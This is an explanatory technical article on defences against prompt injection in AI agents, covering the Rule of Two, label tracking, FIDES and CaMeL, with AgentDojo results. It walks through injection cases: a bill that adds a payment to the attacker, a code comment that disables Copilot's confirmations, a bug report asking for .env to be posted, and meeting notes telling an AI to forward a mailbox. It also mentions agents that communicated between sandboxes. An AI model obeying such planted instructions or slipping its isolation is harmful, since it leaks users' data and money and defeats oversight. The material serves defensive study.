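To translate these rules, give the context one label for secrecy, public or secret, and another for trust. Property A means that the context can become untrusted, and the private-data part of property B means that it can become secret. With property C, the agent can send to places labelled public. The lethal trifecta then amounts to one forbidden case:

block an outside message if the context is secret **and** untrusted

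The strict confidentiality rule blocks the message whenever the context is secret, even if nothing untrusted is present. Willison and Meta allow an agent with B and C to send secrets out, provided that no outsider could have influenced the decision. This resembles what security researchers call robust declassification, and it protects against theft but not against the agent's own mistakes. Suppose Ana's assistant reads only company documents and mistakenly attaches the discount memo to a price quotation. This violates noninterference but complies with the Rule of Two. Meta lists such mistakes among the threats that the rule doesn't address.

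Meta's further examples show how a developer can keep two properties and limit the third:

| Kept | Example | Limit on the third property | Effect on the context's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's details | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses supplied by trusted sources | May become secret and untrusted, so the developer controls what leaves |
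| A and C | Research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins, and the agent gets little private information beyond the request | Stays public, or nearly so |
| B and C | Programming agent that changes a company's internal systems | Software filters everything the agent reads by who wrote it | Stays trusted |

The travel assistant is not allowed to open a web address it composed itself, because the address could contain the user's details. If it can choose from many permitted addresses, its choice could still reveal a little about the user to anyone who sees the requests.

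The Rule of Two depends on what an agent could do during a session, whereas a taint tracker records what the agent has read so far. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a policy called "toxic flow", which applies the trifecta by tracking what the agent has read. The agent can have all three capabilities and can send email after reading either untrusted input or sensitive data, but software blocks its email tool once both have entered the context. The test used a GPT-4.1-mini agent that summarised documents and emailed the summaries, with only five trials of each configuration, so it can't show how often the policy would obstruct ordinary work.

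Ana's reply to her customer fails under both approaches because it combines an untrusted email, a private memo and an outside recipient. Without the memo, the trifecta would no longer apply, but the draft would still be untrusted.

### Harm from only two properties

Willison acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft, and he welcomed Meta's addition of "change state". Meta's original diagram marked every overlap of two properties as "safe", but on reflection he objected that an agent with untrustworthy input and the power to change state can do harm even without access to private data. He saw no neat fix, because an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

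Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, not just private data. An agent without B may write and communicate freely, but only where nothing important to the user's security is at stake, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the word "safe" in the diagram to "lower risk".

The reply meets the objection, but it makes B cover two different concerns. Access to private data concerns confidentiality, while power over a sensitive system concerns integrity, because untrusted text could steer something important. With B defined this broadly, an agent limited to A and C is harmless almost by definition, and the hard part becomes deciding which systems are sensitive. A bank account clearly is, but a company might overlook its outgoing mail, which an assistant could use to promise a customer half price.

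In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol (2026) describes an attack that does harm without leaking data. The example comes from AgentDojo, a suite of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with prompt injections that researchers use to compare defences for agents. A user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the bill tells the agent to pay the attacker a fixed sum as well. Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent makes a payment that the reference agent doesn't, so the attack violates integrity. It doesn't violate confidentiality, because the extra payment reveals nothing that the attacker didn't already know. The trifecta doesn't forbid this attack, because its third ingredient is a channel for stealing data. The Rule of Two does, because the account is a sensitive system.

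A developer could withdraw the payment tool as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol proves that this stops the attack, but it also stops the agent from paying the legitimate bill. A list of approved payees is less disruptive because it blocks payments to the attacker's account but lets the agent pay the bill. An injection could still make the agent pay a listed company twice.

The other two pairs also have weaknesses. An agent with A and B can tell its user something false, as when Copilot takes a wrong bank account number from a stranger's email. Meta counts such misinformation among the less serious harms that the rule does not prevent. The safety of an agent with B and C depends on how well it judges who can be trusted. Meta suggests that Email-Bot could accept mail from close friends. But a friend may forward a stranger's message, or an attacker may take over the friend's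 account, and either way the attacker's text enters the context labelled as trusted.

### Starting again with a fresh context

The Rule of Two lets a task use all three properties if the agent starts a new session between stages. Dongol supports this condition with computer-checked proofs. The proofs model systems in which a trusted planner chooses the agent's steps before it reads any untrusted text, a monitor allows or refuses each tool call, and the language model may obey a hidden instruction whenever that suits the attacker.

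One of the agents handles emails in a loop. It loses certain tools when it reads an email and gets them back for the next round. This protection holds if each round starts with an empty context. If the context carries over, the agent can follow an instruction from the first email once it has the tools back.

The order of events within a session matters too. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares three agents that read an untrusted email, read a secret, and lock the tool for sending messages:

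1. **Email, secret, lock.** A hidden instruction can send the secret before the lock takes effect.
2. **Email, lock, secret.** The secret is safe, but the instruction can send any private data that the agent already held when it started.
3. **Lock, email, secret.** The instruction can send nothing.

Meta allows an agent to switch properties partway through a session. In its example, the agent first uses the internet with A and C, then permanently gives up communication before it accesses internal systems. This is the second of Dongol's orders, so it protects confidentiality only if the agent starts with no private data. Memory saved from an earlier session would count as private data, as would personal details in the user's request.

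A fresh context also gives little protection if an attacker's text can reach it by another route. Suppose an agent with A and C researches a supplier on the web and saves notes that contain the attacker's text. The next day, an agent with B and C reads the notes, which are treated as trusted because the company's own software wrote them. Each session complies with the Rule of Two, but the attacker's text is now in the same context as private data, in an agent that can send messages. The saved text has to keep its untrusted label, as with the memory entries in the CoSnitch attack. A rule about sessions ensures this only if the developer remembers to treat the notes as untrusted input.

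Dongol's general results assume that each hidden instruction triggers a single tool call and that the agent follows a fixed plan, so they don't cover agents that choose each step as they go.

### What a person has to approve

A task that needs all three properties can proceed with a person's approval, but the protection this gives depends on what the person approves. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply that her agent has shown her, and the monitor permits the next message. Instead of sending the reply, the model obeys an instruction in an email and sends a message containing her private data. The monitor allows it because it checks only that she has approved the use of the tool. That message also uses up her approval, so the agent never sends her reply.

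The leak disappears if the monitor permits only the exact message Alice approved. An observer who can time the messages might still learn whether her private data matched the reply, but nothing more. Meta's condition that a person check the contents of Email-Bot's draft must therefore apply to the message the software actually sends.

The agent must not be able to switch off the approval step. A flaw in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) allowed this because the agent could edit its settings file without asking. An attacker could put a comment in a source file instructing the agent to turn off confirmation for every command and then run one. As Dongol notes, the developers of VS Code, the editor in which the agent runs, have since made the agent ask before editing that file.

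People may also stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users accept 97% of the permission requests in Claude Code. Anthropic cites the figure to support a mode that lets the agent work longer on its own, and says that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The figure suggests that users get little practice at refusing, though it doesn't prove that they approve attacks. Even a careful reader can miss a leak. Ana would have approved either of the two polite closings that revealed her company's discount rules.

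### Giving each part of a task to a different agent

Besides starting new sessions, a developer can separate the stages of a task by giving them to different agents, each with its own context. The label on each agent's output is then the join of the labels on only what that agent has read. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes several designs of this kind. AirGapAgent limits the private data that a conversation receives, and IsolateGPT keeps the contexts of different applications apart and controls the messages between them.

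The agents usually have to exchange some data, and that data keeps its labels. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent reads untrusted material and passes bounded hints to a second agent, which performs the privileged actions. The bound limits what an attacker can convey, but the hints come from untrusted text, so a strict tracker would label both the hints and the second agent's output untrusted. Separate agents also need to have no other way to communicate, unlike the OpenAI agents that communicated between sandboxes through a shared package service.

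In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulate how far such separation can reduce label creep. They represent a task as a loop-free graph of tool calls, where an arrow from one call to another means the second needs the first one's result. Each call belongs to one agent. A second graph, the layout, shows which agents can communicate directly. If two agents need to exchange a result but have no direct link, the result takes the shortest route through other agents.

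The simulation uses only two labels, low and high. An agent becomes high when it makes a sensitive call, and also when it receives or forwards anything labelled high. It then stays high for the rest of the task, because the model has no declassification and the agents never clear their memory. The researchers measure the damage to usefulness as

loss = calls that introduce a high label or run under one ÷ all calls

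They compare each layout's loss with that of an ideal layout, which has a direct link wherever one agent needs another's result and no other links. The excess loss is the difference.

### Four calls with and without a hub

A layout can raise the loss, as in a task with four agents that make one call each. Agent A reads a secret and passes it to B. Then C fetches public data and passes it to D.

| Step | All messages go through a hub | Direct links |
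|---|---|---|
| A reads the secret | A becomes high | A becomes high |
| B uses A's result | The hub and B become high | B becomes high |
| C fetches public data | C stays low | C stays low |
| D uses C's result | D becomes high | D stays low |
| **Loss** | **3 of 4 calls** | **2 of 4 calls** |

C stays low in both cases because the simulation passes no context when work moves on to an unrelated call. D uses only public data but becomes high in the first case because that data reached it through a hub that had already handled the secret. The excess loss is 25 percentage points.

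The result depends on the order of the calls and on which agent makes each one. If C and D had made their calls first, the hub would still have been low at that point, and the loss would have been 2 of 4 in both layouts. If A had read the secret and then made C's call as well as its own, all four calls would have counted as high even with direct links.

### Results across larger tasks

For most of their experiments, Gregory and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 calls, with around 20 dependencies in each. They tested nine layouts of agents: a star, in which every agent communicates through a hub; a hierarchy with managers and a supervisor; a ring; a mesh that links every pair of agents; and five random layouts. Since order affects the result, they sampled many possible orders for each task.

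With five agents and four sensitive calls, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring, while the mesh did as well as the ideal layout. An excess of 5 points is one additional high call in a 20-call task. In a separate test with a single sensitive call, the excess grew as tasks got longer.

Layouts with more of the possible links had lower losses. The rank correlation between link density and loss was −0.96, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. But the comparison covers only nine layouts, and the simulation's rules make a strong relationship likely, because labels spread when agents forward messages and a direct link removes the need for forwarding.

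The researchers also increased the number of agents from 5 to 20, with ten sensitive calls in each task. The loss fell because fewer harmless calls shared an agent with a sensitive one. But somebody has to monitor the links between agents, and a mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 of them, so the number rises from 10 to 190. A star with 20 agents needs only 20 links.

Gregory and colleagues suggest sparse random layouts as a compromise. They report that a layout with a 30% chance of a link between any two agents comes close to the mesh, and they expect it to need 70% fewer links. But their five-agent result is weak evidence for the compromise, because the graph they drew at this setting happened to contain seven of the ten possible links, a saving of only 30%.

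Grouping the sensitive calls was more clearly useful. Assigning them to particular agents, as a company might give all its financial queries to one banking agent, reduced the loss in every layout. The loss fell more in the ideal layout than in the imperfect ones, so the excess loss rose.

None of these experiments used a language model. The simulation counts labels, not blocked actions or failed tasks, and a call with a high label may be acceptable, for example if B only saves the secret in a confidential file. The count also includes the calls that read the secrets, so when ten of the 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 50% in every layout. A developer can use the results to compare layouts, but not to predict how much work a real system would have to refuse.

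Loss remained even under the ideal layout, which led Gregory and colleagues to conclude that agents also need ways to declassify data. Some of that loss comes from the assumption that agents never clear their memory, so an agent that has made one sensitive call stays high for every later one. Starting fresh contexts, as Meta recommends, might remove this part, but the researchers didn't test that. The rest comes from the tasks, since B needs A's secret however the agents are linked. Similarly, Ana could have one agent read the customer's email and another read the discount memo, but whichever agent writes a reply based on both will inherit both labels.

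The hub, by contrast, never needed the secret. It became high only because it was an agent and everything it forwarded entered its context. If ordinary software had carried A's result to B without putting it in the hub's context, the hub would have stayed low, and so would D.

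## FIDES: hiding labelled data from the planning model

FIDES, an agent design that Manuel Costa and colleagues at Microsoft presented in May 2025, uses ordinary software to keep data with strict labels out of an agent's context. The software stores the data and gives the model that chooses the agent's next step only a placeholder name. FIDES keeps the worst-case rule but makes it less restrictive in practice by controlling which model receives which document.

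Two years earlier, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) described the problem using an imaginary assistant called Marvin. A user asks Marvin to update a to-do list from the latest email from Julia. Marvin has to read mail to do this, and a stranger could send an email telling it to delete the whole mailbox. Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. The first has the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. Software keeps the untrusted text in variables, and the first model refers to them by name without seeing their contents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) notes that Willison's version also let the first model see restricted answers from the second, such as a choice from a fixed list.

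Costa and colleagues extended this pattern with labels, which software uses to work out which data to hide, and policies, which software checks before every tool call.

### A planner whose label only rises

The planner is the part of an agent that decides which model query or tool call comes next. Costa's group started from a basic planner that keeps everything in one history and tracks labels as follows:

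1. A message arrives, either the user's request or the result of a tool call. The planner adds it to the history, and the history's label L becomes L ⊕ m, where m is the message's label.
2. The model reads the history and proposes a tool call. The call and all its arguments take the label L.
3. Software checks the call against a policy and blocks it if it fails.
4. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result takes the join of the labels of the call, the arguments and any stored data that the tool may have read.

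The developer's instructions and the user's request normally start as trusted and public. Once the agent reads one email from a stranger, L stays untrusted for the rest of the session.

Two policies use these labels. The first permits consequential calls, such as making a payment or deleting a file, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The second permits calls that send data only if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

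The first policy alone lets the agent send data to people who aren't on the data's list of readers, provided nothing untrusted has entered the context. Like the Rule of Two, this is a form of robust declassification, which allows data to go beyond its label only if no attacker could have influenced the release. The second policy alone doesn't stop a prompt injection from triggering a message, but it limits the recipients to people who may read the contents anyway. A developer can also require both policies, which gives the strongest guarantee and blocks the most work.

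In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post to a Teams channel has to satisfy only one of two policies: the agent chose the post in a trusted context, or every member of the channel may read the text. If it satisfies neither, the software asks the user and lists the people who would gain access.

Microsoft also describes a user called Alex who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't yet authorised to see them, has also written to Alex. Only the readers common to both emails may see a reply based on them. That leaves {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send the reply to Marco on its own. With a rule like the one for Teams, this protection works only if the emails count as untrusted. If the company trusted its own employees' mail, the first test would allow the agent to send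 Marco the sales figures.

### Storing results in variables

FIDES checks each tool result before it reaches the history. Results usually have parts. A list of emails, for example, has a sender, a subject and a body for each one, and every part can carry its own label. For a part with label m, the rule is:

- if m → L, the planner sees the part as usual;
- otherwise, software stores the part and its label in a new variable, and the planner sees only the variable's name.

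Everything that enters the history may already flow to L, so L doesn't rise. If the context is already untrusted, further untrusted results appear in full, because hiding them would protect nothing. Costa and colleagues also built a simpler planner that hides every result. FIDES offers the same level of security but hides less, so its planner has more information to use.

The planner can use a variable's name as an argument in a later call. Software replaces the name with the contents just before the tool runs, and the contents keep their own label. A trusted call can therefore have an untrusted argument. A policy for sending messages might require the planner to choose the recipient in a trusted context but accept a message body from a web page.

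If the planner needs information from a variable, it can open the variable, which adds the contents to the history and raises L. It can also send a question about one or more variables to a quarantined model. The answer is stored in another variable, labelled with the join of the context's label and the labels of all the variables used in the question.

The planner can also set the format of the answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. Constrained decoding enforces the format by limiting the quarantined model, at each step, to tokens that fit. The model therefore can't return a paragraph of instructions, even if an attacker's email has completely taken it over.

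### Summarising three emails

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the top three emails in a mailbox and send the summary to someone on Slack. The basic planner reads the emails, writes a summary and tries to send it. Its context is untrusted by then, so the first policy blocks the message. FIDES can do the task in three calls:

1. `read_emails` fetches the emails, and software stores them in a variable.
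2. `query_llm` asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable, and software stores the summary in a second variable.
3. `send_message` sends the contents of the second variable to the person the user named.

The planner never sees the emails or the summary. It chooses the tool and the recipient from the user's request alone, so an email can't redirect the message. Instructions in an email can still make the quarantined model produce an empty or misleading summary. A stricter policy requiring a trusted message body would prevent this, but it would make the task impossible, since any summary of untrusted emails is untrusted.

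### Creating an event only if someone asked for a meeting

In the second task, the agent must check the same three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. Here the planner can't list its calls in advance, because the next call depends on what the emails contain. FIDES proceeds as follows:

1. `read_emails` fetches the emails into a variable.
2. `query_llm` asks the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and allows only yes or no.
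3. `inspect` shows the planner the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, a second `query_llm` extracts the details of the event into another variable.
5. `set_event` creates the event from that variable.

After step 3, the planner's context contains one untrusted word. The plain rule would therefore block step 5, so the policy has to make an exception. FIDES extends the label with the format of the data, ordered from yes/no to a choice from a list to free text. A policy can then apply a limited form of endorsement, accepting a consequential call if the only untrusted content in the context is a yes or no and refusing it if the context contains untrusted free text.

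Step 4 is more dangerous than step 2 because the quarantined model writes free text after reading all three emails. An attacker's email could tell it to copy a sentence from another email into the event's title and add the attacker as a participant. The first policy would block this event if it applied to the arguments as well as the call, but it would also block a genuine event. A weaker version that checks only whether the decision to make the call came from a trusted context would let the copied sentence out. The second policy would block the leak, because the attacker isn't a permitted reader of the other email. Extracting the details from one email at a time would also prevent it, because the model would have no other email to copy from while reading the attacker's.

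The same issue affects Ana's reply to her customer. Under FIDES, the planner sees her request and the public price list, while software hides the customer's email and the discount memo. The planner can have the quarantined model draft a reply using only the email and the price list. Only Ana and the customer may read that draft, so it passes the second policy, and a system that accepts untrusted message bodies can send it without her approval. The customer could still write an email that makes the draft confirm a discount nobody offered.

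If the reply has to use the memo, only Ana may read the draft, so the second policy blocks it. A developer might allow the message anyway because Ana asked for it in a trusted context. But a hidden line in the customer's email could then make the quarantined model quote the memo's largest permitted discount. Declassification is robust here only if the attacker can influence neither whether the agent releases information nor what it releases.

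### How much a one-bit answer can carry

An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits of information. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. A choice among scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A free-text answer of 100 characters, each chosen from the 95 on a standard English keyboard, can carry 100 × log₂ 95, or about 657 bits, which is enough for a set of instructions.

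An attacker can write an email of any length, but the answer to a yes/no question about it gives the planner only two ways to continue. The planner sets the question before it receives any of the attacker's text.

The limit weakens as answers accumulate. With k yes/no answers, the number of possible combinations is 2ᵏ:

| Yes/no answers | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |

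Twenty answers are therefore enough to identify any six-digit security code, of which there are a million. To steal a code this way, an attacker would need the planner to send the right twenty questions, and would need to see what the agent did after each answer. An attacker who wants to steer the agent can choose among about a million paths, but only those that the planner's questions make available.

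The format labels don't record how many answers a context contains. The join of two yes/no formats is still yes/no, so a context with twenty such answers has the same label as a context with one. A developer who wants to limit the number of answers has to count them separately.

The number of bits also does not measure the possible harm. An agent might ask the quarantined model whether an invoice looks correct and pay it if the answer is yes. A fraudster who wrote the invoice needs to control only that one bit. The restricted format prevents the fraudster from adding a second payment or changing the account that the user specified, but it does not stop the payment.

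*MAS-Guard* (2026) took the strict approach in the version of FIDES it used for comparison. The planner could see only yes/no answers and listed values, and longer results stayed hidden until the software delivered the final answer.

### Explicit secrecy

The formal guarantee for FIDES's taint tracking is weaker than noninterference. It is called explicit secrecy, and it rules out forbidden explicit flows but allows implicit ones. Suppose an agent starts with stored data d₁ and carries out a series of tool calls. Let g be the function that describes how those calls change the stored data. Now take any other starting data d₂ that differs from d₁ only in its secrets. The series of calls satisfies explicit secrecy if

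g(d₁) and g(d₂) agree on everything public.

Noninterference compares a run from d₁ with a second run from d₂, in which the agent might choose different calls. Explicit secrecy applies the same g to both, so it covers what a given series of calls does with secret data but does not cover what the choice of those calls reveals. If the agent creates a calendar event only when an email asks for a meeting, a colleague who sees the new event learns that someone asked, and explicit secrecy permits this leak.

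Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because noninterference would be too restrictive. Once an agent had called any tool that might read secrets, it could hardly use a tool that might write somewhere public, since the decision to write might depend on a secret. TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, makes the same compromise, and so do web browsers.

An observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. The timing of calls and the length of network messages can also reveal secrets. The formal model leaves out both and assumes that the language model is deterministic, always producing the same output for the same input. These gaps matter most when an attacker can watch the agent over many sessions, because small leaks add up, as they do with yes/no answers.

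### The AgentDojo test

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has four simulated environments. These contain 97 user tasks (ordinary requests) and 36 injection tasks (goals that an attacker tries to make the agent pursue), and programs check whether the agent completed each task. The researchers paired every user task with every injection task from the same environment. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as both the planning model and the quarantined model, and averaged the results over five runs.

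AgentDojo has no labels, so the group had to add them. For emails, the permitted readers were the sender and the recipients. For integrity, the group marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task in AgentDojo used it. This gives a clear baseline, but every attack then came from a field already marked as untrusted, and a company labelling its own data has no list of the fields that attackers will use.

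The group used three policies. Tools that make payments or bookings, delete files or change passwords required a trusted call, regardless of the arguments' labels. Tools that send messages required either a trusted call or permitted recipients and no untrusted links. Adding participants to an existing event required both a trusted call and permitted recipients.

Without policies, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner. FIDES without policies allowed 21, because nothing prevented its planner from opening a variable and obeying the text inside. Tool Filter, a defence that asks the model to discard unnecessary tools before it starts, allowed 20. With policies, no injections succeeded against either the basic planner or FIDES. The policy checks were therefore enough to stop these attacks, and the variables' role was to let the agent do more legitimate work despite the checks.

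The zeros come from a manual review. AgentDojo's own programs counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies. Across all the planners, the researchers rejected such counts for three reasons. In some cases, AgentDojo counted a call that the policy had blocked. In others, the policy deliberately allowed the action, such as creating a calendar event with no participants. In the rest, the attack changed only the text of an answer, for instance by making the agent recommend a hotel of the attacker's choice. This could still mislead the user, but the policies weren't designed to prevent it. The recommendation keeps its untrusted label, so an interface could warn the user.

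### What the policies cost

The table shows the percentage of user tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

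The second row directly measures the effect of the worst-case rule in a single context. Even without an attack, the basic planner lost about half of its workspace tasks and more than three-quarters of its Slack tasks. FIDES recovered part of the loss in three of the four environments.

Travel was the exception. Many travel tasks use tools that the policies allow in an untrusted context as long as no data reaches the wrong reader, and no travel task sent data to the wrong reader. The policies therefore didn't hurt the basic planner. FIDES's variables brought no benefit here, and GPT-4o often handled them badly, confusing their names or making unnecessary calls.

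The researchers also tested o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Averages over the four environments separate the cost of using variables from the cost of the policies:

| Model | Basic, no policies | FIDES, no policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 61% | 50% |
| o1 | 84% | 78% | 61% |

With GPT-4o, the variables lowered the score by about 24 percentage points and the policies lowered it by a further 11. With o1, the variables lowered it by only 6 points, but the policies lowered it by 17. The better model learned to use the variables, and the policies then blocked it more often. FIDES with o1 also reached 68% in travel, still below the basic planner's 75%.

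Better models can't remove all of the second drawback. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right calls depend on the content of the data. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the resulting payment. The labels don't distinguish a landlord's request for a new standing order from a thief's. FIDES with o1 completed 56% of the banking tasks and 54% of the Slack tasks, which is close to the share of tasks whose calls don't depend on the data. In the workspace and travel tasks, where that share is at least 90%, a better planner could still have improved results considerably.

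Hiding data can also lead the planner to act on too little information. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if there has been a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the transactions' amounts and dates, but their descriptions were hidden in variables. It treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The call complied with the policy, and AgentDojo counted the task as a success.

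The test covered only part of the design. The researchers created variables only when a result would have made the context untrusted, not when it would have made the context more secret, so Ana's discount memo would have entered the planner's context. They also left out the restricted answer formats, which they considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, so the results don't show how many data-dependent tasks the agent could complete with a yes/no answer. The attack followed a fixed pattern that listed tool calls for the agent to make. This matters little for the explicit flows that the policies forbid, because software blocks the call however persuasive the text is. But an attacker who had studied the policies might have targeted what they permit, such as the contents of an untrusted message body.

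### Later tests

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them from the same Microsoft group, argued that these comparisons make defences look too expensive. An undefended agent scores well only because the test lets it take every action freely. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask a person to approve most consequential actions. The fairer comparison is how much an agent can do without asking. The group therefore measured how many tasks each agent could complete with no approvals, and how many approvals it needed in total over the tasks that it completed. With o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, the results on AgentDojo were:

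| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic, with labels and policies | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

On this measure, labels are a benefit because they show which calls need no approval. The argument assumes that a careful company wouldn't let an undefended agent act alone. A company willing to take that risk would still see FIDES as a loss.

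Prudentia is the group's improved version of FIDES. The original planner isn't given the policies and gets information about them only when software blocks a call. Prudentia's planner is given the label of its own context and a description of each tool's policy. Before it opens a variable, it must give a reason and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can also request the user's endorsement of a variable's contents. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a consequential call, the planner needs one approval with endorsement and ten without. With o4-mini, a slightly later model, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, although FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%).

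Endorsing an email carries more risk than approving one call. If the user overlooks an eleventh item that an attacker has added, the agent carries it out without asking again. The experiment didn't measure how often this would happen, because it counted approvals on tasks without attacks and assumed that the user would grant them. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer an equivalent request for declassification. They have the user approve each call instead, because whether a release of private data is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

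They also tested Prudentia on WASP, a set of attacks on agents that use simulated GitLab and Reddit websites. No attack succeeded with any of the four models tested, and the agent needed no approvals. But the user's tasks were easy for this kind of design, because the agent only had to upvote a post or add a comment, which it could do without reading anything other users had written.

Other groups have found similar losses from the strict policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* applied FIDES's policy on AgentDojo through a different enforcement system, and the agent completed 33.2% of the tasks when there was no attack. It completed 62.5% under a policy based on where data came from, and 83.7% with only AgentDojo's built-in defence. The 33.2% is best compared with the basic planner's results, because the experiment tested the policy more than the FIDES planner. *The LLMbda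 Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that plans before it reads any data, completed only 37.5% of the banking tasks, a lower share than before its policies were turned on. TypeGuard, which has comparable policies, fell from 15 to 8 of the 21 Slack tasks.

FIDES can also use many more tokens than CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It reported that the two versions completed a similar share of tasks, but the FIDES version added 29.6 times the tokens that an undefended agent used, while the CaMeL version added 1.88 times. FIDES called its planner again at every step with the full history, whereas CaMeL called it once.

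There is less evidence about stronger attacks. *A2M* (2026) tested an optimised attack against a defence modelled on FIDES, using one language model, and between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the attacker's goal. The result shows that a system with labels and checks can still let attacks through, but it doesn't refute FIDES's guarantee, because the defence tested wasn't the original system.

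*APPA* (2026) describes software designed to reduce task failures without weakening the labels. When a policy blocks a tool call, the software searches for a permitted alternative, using changes the developer registered in advance. It also checks each tool result before adding it to the model's context.

### FIDES in Microsoft's tools

Microsoft released FIDES on 20 May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) works through an agent that sorts reports of software faults on GitHub. An attacker files a report that looks genuine but ends with an instruction to read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and post its contents as a public comment. With the hiding of variables switched off, the attack proceeds as follows:

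1. The agent reads the report, and its context becomes untrusted.
2. The model obeys the instruction and reads the file. The software allows this, but the context becomes private.
3. The model tries to post the comment. The tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the call and asks the user.

The instruction fools the model, but the passwords do not leak. By default, Agent Framework also hides untrusted results in variables, so the planning model would not have read the instruction. That setting requires extra calls to a quarantined model and means the agent works from summaries.

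The same example shows how a coarse label causes unnecessary refusals. Microsoft gives the agent a file-reading tool partly so that it can quote relevant code, but the tool labels every file private. If the agent quoted code that is public on GitHub, the software would still stop the comment and ask for approval.

A more serious weakness is that Agent Framework treats the results of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, the least restrictive label possible. A developer who connects a mailbox and forgets to label it gets no protection from the emails in it. Microsoft has asked users whether such tools should count as untrusted instead. It is also considering ways to let labels expire, because one untrusted report currently affects the rest of the run.

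Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to add experimental label tracking to GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent that runs in a terminal. Microsoft says the tracking enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools. GitHub's connector for agents can now label results from public repositories as public and untrusted, and results from private ones as private and trusted. This would stop the theft of private code that Willison described, which used this connector. But a private repository can contain text from outsiders, such as a customer's error report that an employee has pasted in, and the connector would label that text trusted.

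Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to the results of tools from other suppliers. To connect a tool, a developer has to describe the structure of its output, write a function that computes the output's labels, and write or choose a policy for the tool.

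## CaMeL and SPA: fixing the plan before any data is read

FIDES calls its planner again after every tool result, so software has to decide each time how much of the result the planner may see. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, avoids this decision because its planning model writes a complete program from the user's request alone, before any tool runs, and never sees the results. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents the design. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where a capability is a tag on a value that records where the value came from and who may read it.

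The planning model writes a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, attaches the tags and checks a policy before each tool call. To extract a detail from text, such as a name or a date, the program calls a quarantined model, as FIDES does, and sets the format of the answer.

### One request, line by line

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works from an example in the CaMeL paper. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Suppose that the user is Ana, and that Bob and a supplier called Carl also attended and can edit the notes. The planning model might write:

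```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes, Email)
title    = ask_quarantined("document Bob asked for", notes, Text)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

As the interpreter runs the first four lines, it records these tags:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The notes file | Ana, Bob, Carl |
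| `address` | The notes file, through the quarantined model | Ana, Bob, Carl |
| `title` | The notes file, through the quarantined model | Ana, Bob, Carl |
| `document` | Ana's drive, using a title from the notes file | Ana, Bob |

Suppose Carl adds two sentences to the notes. One gives a false address for Bob, and the other tells any AI system reading the notes to forward Ana's whole mailbox there. The mailbox instruction fails because the only model that reads it has no tools, and no line of the program forwards a mailbox. Carl can't add such a line because the planning model finished the program before anyone opened the notes.

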